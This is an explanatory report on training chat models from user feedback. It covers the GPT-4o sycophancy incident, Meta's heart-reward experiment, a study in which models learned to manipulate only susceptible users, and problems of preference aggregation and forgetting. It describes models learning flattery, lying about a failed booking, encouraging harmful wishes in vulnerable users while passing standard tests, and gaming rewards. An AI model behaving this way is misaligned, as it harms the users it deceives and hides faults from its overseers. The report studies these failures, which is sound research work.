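Researchers who did repeat the cycle in conversation used other AI models to play the users. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who preferred short, casual summaries. After 50 interactions, a 4-billion-parameter model's summaries beat those of its original version more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Li and colleagues ran two rounds of training, collecting new simulated feedback on the updated model in between, and their 8-billion-parameter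 model improved both times.

Simulated users are much easier to learn from than real ones. Li and colleagues had an AI annotator check whether feedback was relevant and specific, identified a problem and gave the model something to act on. Simulated feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks and real feedback in 50.4%. The difference was almost as large when they compared similar kinds of task. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations with real users in WildFeedback also ended after a single answer, and Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop them because the method cannot learn from a person who doesn't write back.

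## What happened when models were trained on user reactions

OpenAI and Meta have each trained a chat model using real people's reactions as a reward. Both models did well with users in A/B tests but were worse in other ways. Neither company let its model learn live, so the results show that this kind of reward can have these effects even with batch training. Researchers have relied on simulated users to study what happens when the training is repeated.

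### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and the new reward from thumbs ratings. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose this version. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of a candidate that staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

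HH also did well in the offline evaluations. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. In OpenAI's milder account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, so testers had only their impressions to weigh against the good evaluation results, and the company released HH.

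Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

That version, called GG, was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG, which dated from late March. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding, so OpenAI made GG the default again. A company may not want to restore a checkpoint from before a fault began, even if it has saved one.

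OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said it thought the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler conclusion from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The ratings were probably an important cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they would have caused the problem alone.

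OpenAI promised to let faults in behaviour block a launch, add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and announce even subtle updates. It also said it would change how it used feedback to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

### What a batch failure implies for live learning

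HH came from ordinary batch training, not live learning, so the case shows that freezing a model doesn't protect users from the effects of a bad reward.

OpenAI's staff had time to talk to HH and voice their doubts, though the company overruled them. A five-hour update cycle like Composer's would leave very little time to catch a mistake this way. Between Friday and Sunday evening, such a cycle could have put about ten more checkpoints into service, all trained on reactions to a model that already flattered people. Training on them might have corrected the fault, since many users complained, or made it worse, since users in the A/B test had liked HH. OpenAI has not published the ratings from that weekend, so there is no way to tell.

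### How much weight tips the balance

Counting users' approval can tip a reward towards flattery, and another invented example shows how much weight that takes. Suppose the total reward is the main reward plus w times the user reward:

| | Main reward | User reward | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.30 | 1.65 |

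The honest answer scores 0.4 higher on the main reward, and the flattering answer scores 0.3 higher on the user reward. The flattering answer therefore has the higher total when 0.3w is greater than 0.4, so the weight w on the user reward must exceed about 1.33.

Only the ratio between the two weights matters. If the company leaves w at 1 but other changes to training reduce the main reward's weight from 1 to 0.7, the honest answer scores 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10 and the flattering one 0.42 + 0.70 = 1.12. The flattering answer now scores higher, even though the user reward hasn't changed. This may be the kind of effect OpenAI meant when it said that several changes had weakened its primary signal.

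A lead of 0.02 or 0.05 looks too small to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why it can matter a great deal. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's preferences.) They analyse training that pursues reward but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of answer y to prompt x is:

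P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the total reward, β is how strongly training favors higher reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model can give only the two answers in the table, flatters 20% of the time before training, and trains with w at 1.5. The odds of flattery start at 0.25, and training multiplies them by exp(0.05β). With β at 10, the model flatters 29% of the time. With β at 50, it flatters 75% of the time. The result also depends on the starting rate. With β at 50, a model that flattered 0.1% of the time before training would reach only 1.2%.

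Applying the formula several times roughly approximates live learning. Suppose each update has a gentle β of 10 and penalises only movement away from the previous checkpoint. Each update then multiplies the odds of flattery by the same factor, so flattery rises from 20% to 29%, 40%, 53%, 65% and finally 75%. Five gentle updates have the same effect as one strong one, and at five hours each they would take about a day. A company could prevent this build-up by penalising movement away from the original checkpoint instead, but that would also limit how much the model could learn. The calculation assumes that people's reactions stay the same, but they might tire of flattery as it became more common.

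### A/B tests as selection

The A/B test also favoured flattery, because OpenAI used it to choose HH from several candidates, partly by whether people came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them that the company watches this rate because returning users show that ChatGPT is useful. People often do return because it is useful, but some return because it flatters them, and the rate includes both groups.

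Shapira and colleagues analyse software that draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They prove that this selection makes a trait more common whenever answers with that trait tend to rank near the top. Choosing among models works in much the same way. Suppose a company has five candidate models that vary at random in how much they flatter and how often users return to them, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. The candidate with the best return rate will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for returns, and so about 0.58 above the mean for flattery. If each new group of candidates varies around the last winner, flattery rises by about 2.9 standard deviations in five releases, even though training never rewards it.

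Real releases also include deliberate corrections, which would normally slow the drift. But OpenAI's A/B test had the same weakness as Cursor's, because the company used thumbs ratings both to train the April update and to judge it.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta ran a cleaner experiment, because it changed only the weight on user reactions in training. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do this for about one reply in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted that a new user would still be active in the second week.

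The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the predicted heart had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
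|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score, offline | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations, offline | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, since the margin of error runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. Even that margin is probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

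The heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They improved most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Hearts were a bad guide to accuracy, as the reward model could not reliably distinguish factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom give hearts to refusals.

The goodbyes arose because users often add a heart as a conversation ends. A message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The version with the highest heart weight began to close conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again after each further message. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with users returning, but training on them made the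 model end conversations early.

This was also batch training, and Han and colleagues didn't report retraining on users' reactions to the new versions. But the experiment directly tested a reward that continuous training might use. A company that chose among the three versions by hearts alone would have released the one with the worst habit.

### Manipulation aimed at a susceptible few

In both of those cases the change affected users in general. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had earlier tested whether a model could learn to mistreat only the users who would reward it. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that behaved well in almost all of their tests, and used other AI models to play its users. In every round they collected positive and negative ratings of the newest version and trained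 it on them, which made their procedure closer to live learning than OpenAI's or Meta's.

| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after the user took the risk | Leave out the dangers |
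| Politics | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. It was unrealistic for every user in the therapy conversations to reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated that test with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the susceptible users from background text about each user, which hinted, for example, that someone depended heavily on the chatbot. The result held even when the text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

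Such a small group was enough because training rewards a model for treating susceptible users differently, however few they are. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouraging a harmful wish earns 1 from each of them and −1 from anyone else. A model that encouraged everybody would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. A model that encouraged only the susceptible users would average 0.02, since it would lose nothing with the others.

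When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests missed the result. Reading conversations at random would not help much either, because a tester who read 100 would expect to find two with susceptible users and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

The researchers tried two remedies, with disappointing results. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, though unevenly. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying about the failed booking, but the model learned to steer users away from booking at all.

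Williams and colleagues picked situations where they expected trouble, and they call the setup for risky choices unrealistic. Their models were also small by current standards. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model targeted manipulation, but weak evidence of how often that would happen with real people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't settle the matter, because they cover a whole spring and summer, while HH was in service for a few days, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no evidence that ChatGPT had learned to single out vulnerable people.

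### How strongly people prefer agreement

Later work suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than the GPT-4o case implies, except in some kinds of conversation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences between answers. An AI grader scored how far each answer sided with the user, and its judgments matched human labels about 92% of the time.

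In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two models, voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 10.6 points in a collection of paid workers' choices and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was often right.

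In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose to 23.4 points when a user made an invalid moral claim, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's gap also grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena is the closest to ordinary chat traffic, since its voters are real users on an open platform. Rewards based on such votes would push a model towards agreement in some of the conversations where agreement does the most damage. Community Alignment's results suggest that a company could reduce this effect by choosing whom it asks for feedback and how it asks.

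Replacing users with AI judges has its own risks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the judges' instructions played those values down.

Models can still be sycophantic when their weights are frozen. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A company that relies on saved notes about users instead of continuously updating the model therefore still has to test for sycophancy.

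### A year of nightly updates

Hardly anyone has studied what happens when a model learns from reactions for weeks. Kongsilp (2026) did so in *Learning through Discernment*, a November paper, using 127 simulated runs, some a year long. The models were Qwen3 versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and a judge chose which attempts it should learn from. Overnight training then updated an adapter.

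Most runs took place in a simulated online shop, where the 0.6-billion-weight model began with a score of about 13 out of 100. The outcome depended heavily on the judge:

| What chose the lessons | Average score after 14 days | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome of each purchase | 62 to 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model's own judgement | 27 | Not tested |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 15 to 23 | 5 after a year |
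| A separate reader of users' reactions, second version | 23 | Not tested |
| The same reader, third version | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

The second reader's average combines very different results. Two of its five runs reached 55 and 57, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In those three, the reader had mistaken users politely giving up for success. In one attempt, the model bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt the top score.

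The third reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. In a test on recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of surrenders and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But it accepted only about two lessons a day. The scores of those four runs then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60 for reasons Kongsilp doesn't know, although nearly all their lessons were correct.

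Across 97 of the 14-day runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to finish with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces mostly failures for the judge to choose from. The first night is better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used a reader, seven had a failed attempt among that night's lessons, and six of those seven finished with scores between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 finished that low.

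A second set of runs used simulated customer service, where customers could not see whether the model had changed their booking or order. The third reader correctly identified that customers were pleased, but 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes also lowered the rate, from 23% to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks. With three runs per method, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance.

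These models are tiny compared with a frontier chat model, and every user was simulated. Kongsilp designed the shoppers and built the third reader after seeing how the shoppers had misled the second. In the shop, models mostly learned to complete a purchase, and the ones that collapsed had stopped buying. A single mistake could ruin a run because the reader accepted at most six lessons on the first night. A chat service with millions of reactions would average out a few misread ones, but it would not average out sincere thanks for work that users can't check.

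### Can better rewards and monitoring fix this?

The evidence partly supports the argument that all these failures came from particular rewards, which engineers can repair. Meta's version with a heart weight of 0.1 gained hearts without the repeated goodbyes, though it was slightly less helpful. Han and colleagues propose counting hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness, which should stop a model from earning hearts with unwanted farewells. Cursor found and corrected Composer's reward hacks while training it on live use. OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, flattered people much less than GPT-4o had.

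Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact fix, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop such agreement from increasing. In the invented example with w at 1.5, a penalty of 0.05 gives the honest and flattering answers the same total, so training would leave flattery at 20% rather than remove it. The method also requires detecting that the user's belief is false, which is hard in the moral and personal conversations where agreement can do the most harm.

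Repairs like these depend on someone having identified the fault. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI had not made such a test part of its release process. OpenAI can now test every candidate model for flattery, but not for habits that nobody has thought of. Fixing one fault may also uncover another, as suggested by Kongsilp's successive readers and by the booking model that stopped lying and began dissuading users. If a model were updated continuously from user traffic, each update might strengthen such habits while staff were still looking for them.

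A more promising approach is to limit which reactions count. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's reaction only when the user could check the result, and also using verified outcomes wherever they exist. This suits coding better than chat, because it would exclude reactions to most advice about health, money and relationships, at least until the outcome was known.

The company also has to act on what monitoring finds. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers noticed the problem before release, but the company relied on its metrics and released the model anyway. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

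Some users wanted the agreeable model back. Fortune (2026) reported that many of them protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune estimated to be about 100,000 people. Their attachment would have raised GPT-4o's score under a reward built from ratings and return visits.

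## Whether one shared update can serve users who want different things

The people who wanted GPT-4o back and the people who complained about its flattery had used the same model, and OpenAI could not satisfy both groups with one set of weights. A better reward would not solve this, because some users would want what others dislike even if every user reacted honestly and software interpreted every reaction correctly. An update to shared weights has to balance these preferences, and the usual training methods can produce a balance that nobody would deliberately choose.

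### How a majority becomes a rule

Suppose a model can answer a question briefly or at length. Most users slightly prefer the short answer, and the rest strongly prefer the long one:

| | Share of users | Benefit from a short answer | Benefit from a long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefer short | 70% | 1 | 0 |
| Strongly prefer long | 30% | 0 | 4 |
| Average over all users | | 0.7 | 1.2 |

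Short answers win a vote by 70 to 30, but long answers benefit users more on average. A model that gave each user the kind they prefer would raise the average benefit further, to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9.

A reward model often learns from comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks one. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of picking answer a over answer b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

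P(a over b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

Training adjusts the rewards to best fit the recorded choices. Here, people pick the short answer 70% of the time, so its reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The 4 in the table does not affect this result. The reward model would learn the same scores from a single person who mildly preferred short answers and sometimes changed her mind.

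Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more likely, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, such as the checkpoint before training. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the penalty has weight λ, the ideal result is given by the formula used earlier for flattery, with 1/λ in place of β. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the odds of a short answer become exp(0.847/0.1), or about 4,800 to 1. The trained model then answers briefly 99.98% of the time, and the average benefit is 0.7 instead of 1.2. If only 55% of people preferred short answers, the model would still give them 88% of the time, and a 60% majority would raise this to 98%.

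A penalty of 1 would preserve the original 70–30 split, but it would also slow down everything else the model could learn. In a live loop, it would not protect the minority for long, because repeated updates can add up, as they did in the flattery example. After ten updates, hardly anyone would see a long answer, so users would have few chances to show they liked one.

### What comparisons leave out

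Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the person is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on customers' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most of them a little and badly harms the few who need it.

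With unlimited data and evenly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is each answer's average share of the vote against the other answers. The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers people see. Suppose 60% of users like a short answer best, then a long answer with a summary, then a long answer without one. The other 40% like the long answer with a summary best and the short answer least. The short answer gets 60% of the vote against each of the others, for an average of 60%. The long answer with a summary gets 40% against the short answer and 100% against the long answer without a summary, for an average of 70%, so it wins. If the model stopped writing long answers without summaries, the short answer would win instead, even though users' preferences hadn't changed.

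Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone, however many there are, are not always enough to identify the answer with the highest average benefit. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly if people's judgements vary in the same way for every answer. Asking people how much each answer was worth to them would recover the average, provided they could all answer accurately on the same scale.

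Reactions in a live product may carry some of this missing information, because people who care more may react more often. If the 30% who want long answers reacted four times as often as the others, they would supply 63% of the reactions, and the update would favor long answers. But the result would be the same if they clicked more out of habit, and the company couldn't easily tell which was the reason.

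People's inconsistency can help too. In the model from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), people with a weak preference often pick the answer they like less, while people with a strong preference rarely do. The chance of picking the preferred answer is 1/(1 + exp(−s × gain)), where gain is how much more that answer benefits the person and s measures how consistently people choose. In the invented case, with benefits scaled so that the gains are 0.25 and 1, if s is 3, people with the weak preference pick short answers 68% of the time and people with the strong one pick long answers 95% of the time. Long answers then win with 51% of all choices. If s is 5, both groups choose more consistently and short answers win with 55%.

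Gölz and colleagues measure the harm by dividing the best achievable average benefit by the average benefit the trained model delivers. They call the worst case of this ratio the distortion. In the original invented case, the ratio is 1.2/0.7, or about 1.7. They prove that when each user makes only one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least (s/2)(1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s). When s is 5, this bound is about 2.5, so for some population even the best method would deliver at most about 40% of the achievable benefit.

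Standard training can do much worse. When the model has to stay close to its reference, the worst case grows exponentially with s. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win votes against any permitted rival, comes close to the theoretical minimum. But it would still favour short answers in the original 70–30 case, because they win the vote. These results describe the hardest populations, and real users may be easier to serve.

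### Training for the group that does worst

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how badly a single reward can serve one group. They compare a model trained on everyone's reward with one trained only on the group's own reward, and prove a minimum for the difference. In simplified form:

shortfall ≥ C · ε · (1 − η)

η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C depends on the penalty and other details of training. If two groups have equally distinctive preferences, the minimum is 1.8 times as large for a group that supplies 10% of the feedback as for a group that supplies half.

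The researchers then trained a reward model on choices from two groups with opposing preferences, which GPT-4 simulated. As one group came to dominate the data, the reward model became worse than a coin toss at predicting the other group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
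| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

They propose learning several reward models. Software assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts her choices, retrains each reward model on its own group, and repeats. In their experiment, this process sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. Each step of reinforcement learning then trains the chat model for whichever group it currently serves worst. On the preferences in the table, the resulting model beat the untrained one in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60.0% for the other. When the chat model was trained on a single reward with a 10:1 majority, those figures were 55.1% and 45.1%.

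This remedy also involves a choice about fairness. In the invented case, without a penalty, it would produce a model that answered briefly 80% of the time, giving each group an average benefit of 0.8. No group would get zero, but the overall average would be lower than the 1.2 from always answering at length. Each user would also get a mixture of short and long answers, because the model still would not know who was asking. The experiment had only two clearly different groups, whereas a chat service would have to discover how many groups it had.

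### How much people disagree

Users disagree about some things much more than others. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 models in late 2023. Most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered in a model, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed much less on whether a model should share their values, which averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

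At the start of each conversation, participants rated answers from up to four models. In a sample chosen to represent the US population, people would pick the best-liked model only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others chosen at random, compared with 25% by chance. But the 45% figure overstates the disagreement if several answers were about equally good and people picked almost at random. Kirk and colleagues also encouraged participants to discuss their values and controversial subjects in two thirds of the conversations, which may have increased disagreement. Better evidence comes from people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, and still rated the answers differently.

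*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a newer study by Meta, used more ordinary requests. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among answers that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. Many preferred a balance, but every country had substantial numbers of people who leaned each way. The study also tested 21 models, whose English answers consistently leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of values in those answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

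This matters for live learning because users can react only to answers the model gives. Suppose a model always offers secular comfort to people who say they are struggling with a loss. Some would have preferred comfort that drew on their faith, but thumbs ratings would never show it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, sets of four ordinary answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. When the researchers used ordinary answers to train models to favour particular values, the results were close to chance. When they used the more varied answers, the trained models beat the originals in about 70 to 90% of comparisons.

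A company could give live users more varied answers to learn from their reactions, but some people would get answers they didn't want. Written feedback avoids part of this problem because users can ask for something the model didn't offer, such as a prayer when they are grieving.

### Telling the model who is asking

The invented conflict disappears if the reward model also takes a description of the user, p, as input. The reward for an answer y to a request x is then r(y | x, p) instead of r(y | x). Short answers can earn a high reward with some users and a low one with others, and a single set of weights can learn to give each group the length it prefers.

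Meta tested this idea in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. An AI model read WildChat users' past conversations and summarised what each user seemed to like. Among 5,000 users, 36.0% appeared to want concise answers and 49.9% expansive ones, a conflict much like the one in the invented case. On tone, 84.5% preferred serious answers and 4.9% casual ones, so averaging users' preferences would disappoint fewer people on tone than on length.

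For each request, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, wrote 64 answers. A reward model that could see the user's profile scored them, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The researchers compared this with training on the same requests without profiles. An AI judge then compared each model's answers with the ones ChatGPT had originally given:

| Share of comparisons won | Fit with the user | Following the request | Overall |
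|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Reward without profiles | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Reward with profiles | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, but the profiles added 8.3 points for fit. Ten people also judged a sample of answers and preferred the profile-trained model to the untrained one 74.0% of the time. They did not compare the profile-trained model with the one trained without profiles, so only the AI judge's scores support the 8.3-point gain.

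A related experiment suggests that shared training helps even with personalisation. The researchers trained one model on the conversations of 1,268 people and another on a similar amount of data from just 10. The first did better, presumably because it had to learn how to adapt to different people.

This approach stores details about each user as text, as companies' existing memory features do, and trains the model to use them. It doesn't require live learning. But it works only for preferences that a profile can describe, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that profiles can make a model more sycophantic.

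### An adapter for each user

A company could instead put each person's lessons into a separate adapter. In the common design, LoRA, the adapter changes a matrix of weights, W, by adding the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix W contains about 67 million weights, while B and A together could contain 262,144. An adapter for the query and value matrices in each layer of Llama 3 70B would then have about 33 million weights and take up 66 MB. Adapters for a million users would take up 66 TB, which a large company can afford to store.

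Adapters for individual users are harder to use than to store. Chips run chat models efficiently by processing many people's requests together with the same weights. If 1,000 users each needed a different adapter, the chips would have to hold another 66 GB, nearly half the size of the model, and do a separate calculation for each user.

The larger difficulty is that each user provides too little data. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that one working session can teach a person a great deal but contains too little data to change a model's weights usefully. Even paid participants provide little data each. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' dataset were paid $28 to $90 an hour, and the median participant made 67 comparisons. In PRISM the median was 19.

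If a user picks short answers 70% of the time, 67 comparisons would almost certainly reveal that preference. But if the comparisons were spread over about 20 preferences, each preference would get about three. The majority of three choices would point to the wrong preference 22% of the time, so an adapter trained on them would learn several preferences backwards.

Cursor collects billions of tokens for each update of Composer. Someone who exchanged 20,000 tokens a week with a chat model would take about 960 years to produce one billion, while a business with 10,000 such employees would take five weeks. An adapter for an organisation is therefore much more plausible than one for a person, and the cost of running it could be spread across thousands of employees.

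Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work. They argue that live learning suits this because the data already comes from the people the model is meant to serve. They report no results from such tailoring, and their method needs large batches, which limits how small a group it could serve.

More efficient methods might lower that limit. Using self-distillation, Kleine Buening and colleagues taught a small model one simulated user's taste in summaries in 50 interactions, but that user was unusually consistent and wanted only one thing. Patel also suggests that a model could practise in simulations it builds of a user's work, which he calls dreaming. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games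 for every real step. He admits that the idea is speculative and that the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

### Skills that fade from lack of use

Shared updates can also harm users whose preferences don't conflict with anyone else's. The same weights support many skills, so changing them to improve one skill can damage another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rare skills are especially vulnerable because so little of the training data involves them.

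Suppose half of a model's traffic concerns programming and 0.01%, or 100 replies in a million, concerns Icelandic contracts. An update raises the quality of programming answers by 1 point and lowers that of contract answers by 20. The average over all traffic still rises by 0.5 − 0.002 = 0.498 points, so training would favour this update, as would an A/B test that measured only the average.

Updating every few hours makes the data for each update less balanced. Two months of traffic includes users in every time zone, both school terms and holidays, and the annual rush of tax questions. A five-hour batch mainly represents the people who were awake and what they needed that day.

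Li and colleagues provide some recent evidence that training on feedback can improve one kind of task while harming another. They tested Qwen3-8B on tasks grouped by the length of the request and the answer. An AI model supplied the feedback. One method trained the model to copy preferred answers, another used self-distillation from each whole message, and the third was their own method, which separates corrections from optional refinements:

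| Length of request and answer | Before training | Copying answers | Self-distillation | Separated feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request, short answer | 59.7 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| Short request, long answer | 53.7 | 49.3 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| Long request, short answer | 36.6 | 37.8 | 38.6 | 45.2 |
| Long request, long answer | 46.7 | 46.0 | 42.1 | 49.7 |

Self-distillation raised scores on three groups of tasks and lowered the score on the fourth by 4.6 points. The training and test data came from the same collections, so a skill can get worse even when the training data includes it. A second model, Ministral3-14B, also lost almost 5 points on long requests with long answers. Separating the feedback avoided losses in all four groups for both models.

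General knowledge declined less. Ministral3-14B lost only 0.11 points on MMLU-Pro after one round of training on real feedback with the separated method, which could easily be chance. But if the model were updated every five hours, and each update lowered its score by 0.01 points, the score would fall by 17.5 points in a year if the losses added up. Forgetting may also be why some of Kongsilp's models got worse despite learning from correct lessons.

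One way to limit forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of older skills into each new batch. If a company split a tenth of every batch evenly among 100 rare skills, each would get 0.1% of the data, ten times the share of Icelandic contracts in the traffic. But the company would have to know which skills to protect. To keep the data on-policy, it would also have to give the old requests to the current model and score the new answers without the original users to judge them.

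Another remedy is to penalise changes from the original model's behaviour. In simplified form, Li and colleagues train their main adapter to minimise:

KL(adapted model, model that has read the correction) + λ · KL(adapted model, original model)

The first term trains the model to make the correction, and the second limits side effects. But the software calculates both only on the conversations in the training data. If no conversation there involves an Icelandic contract, the penalty doesn't directly measure changes in the model's skill with Icelandic contracts.

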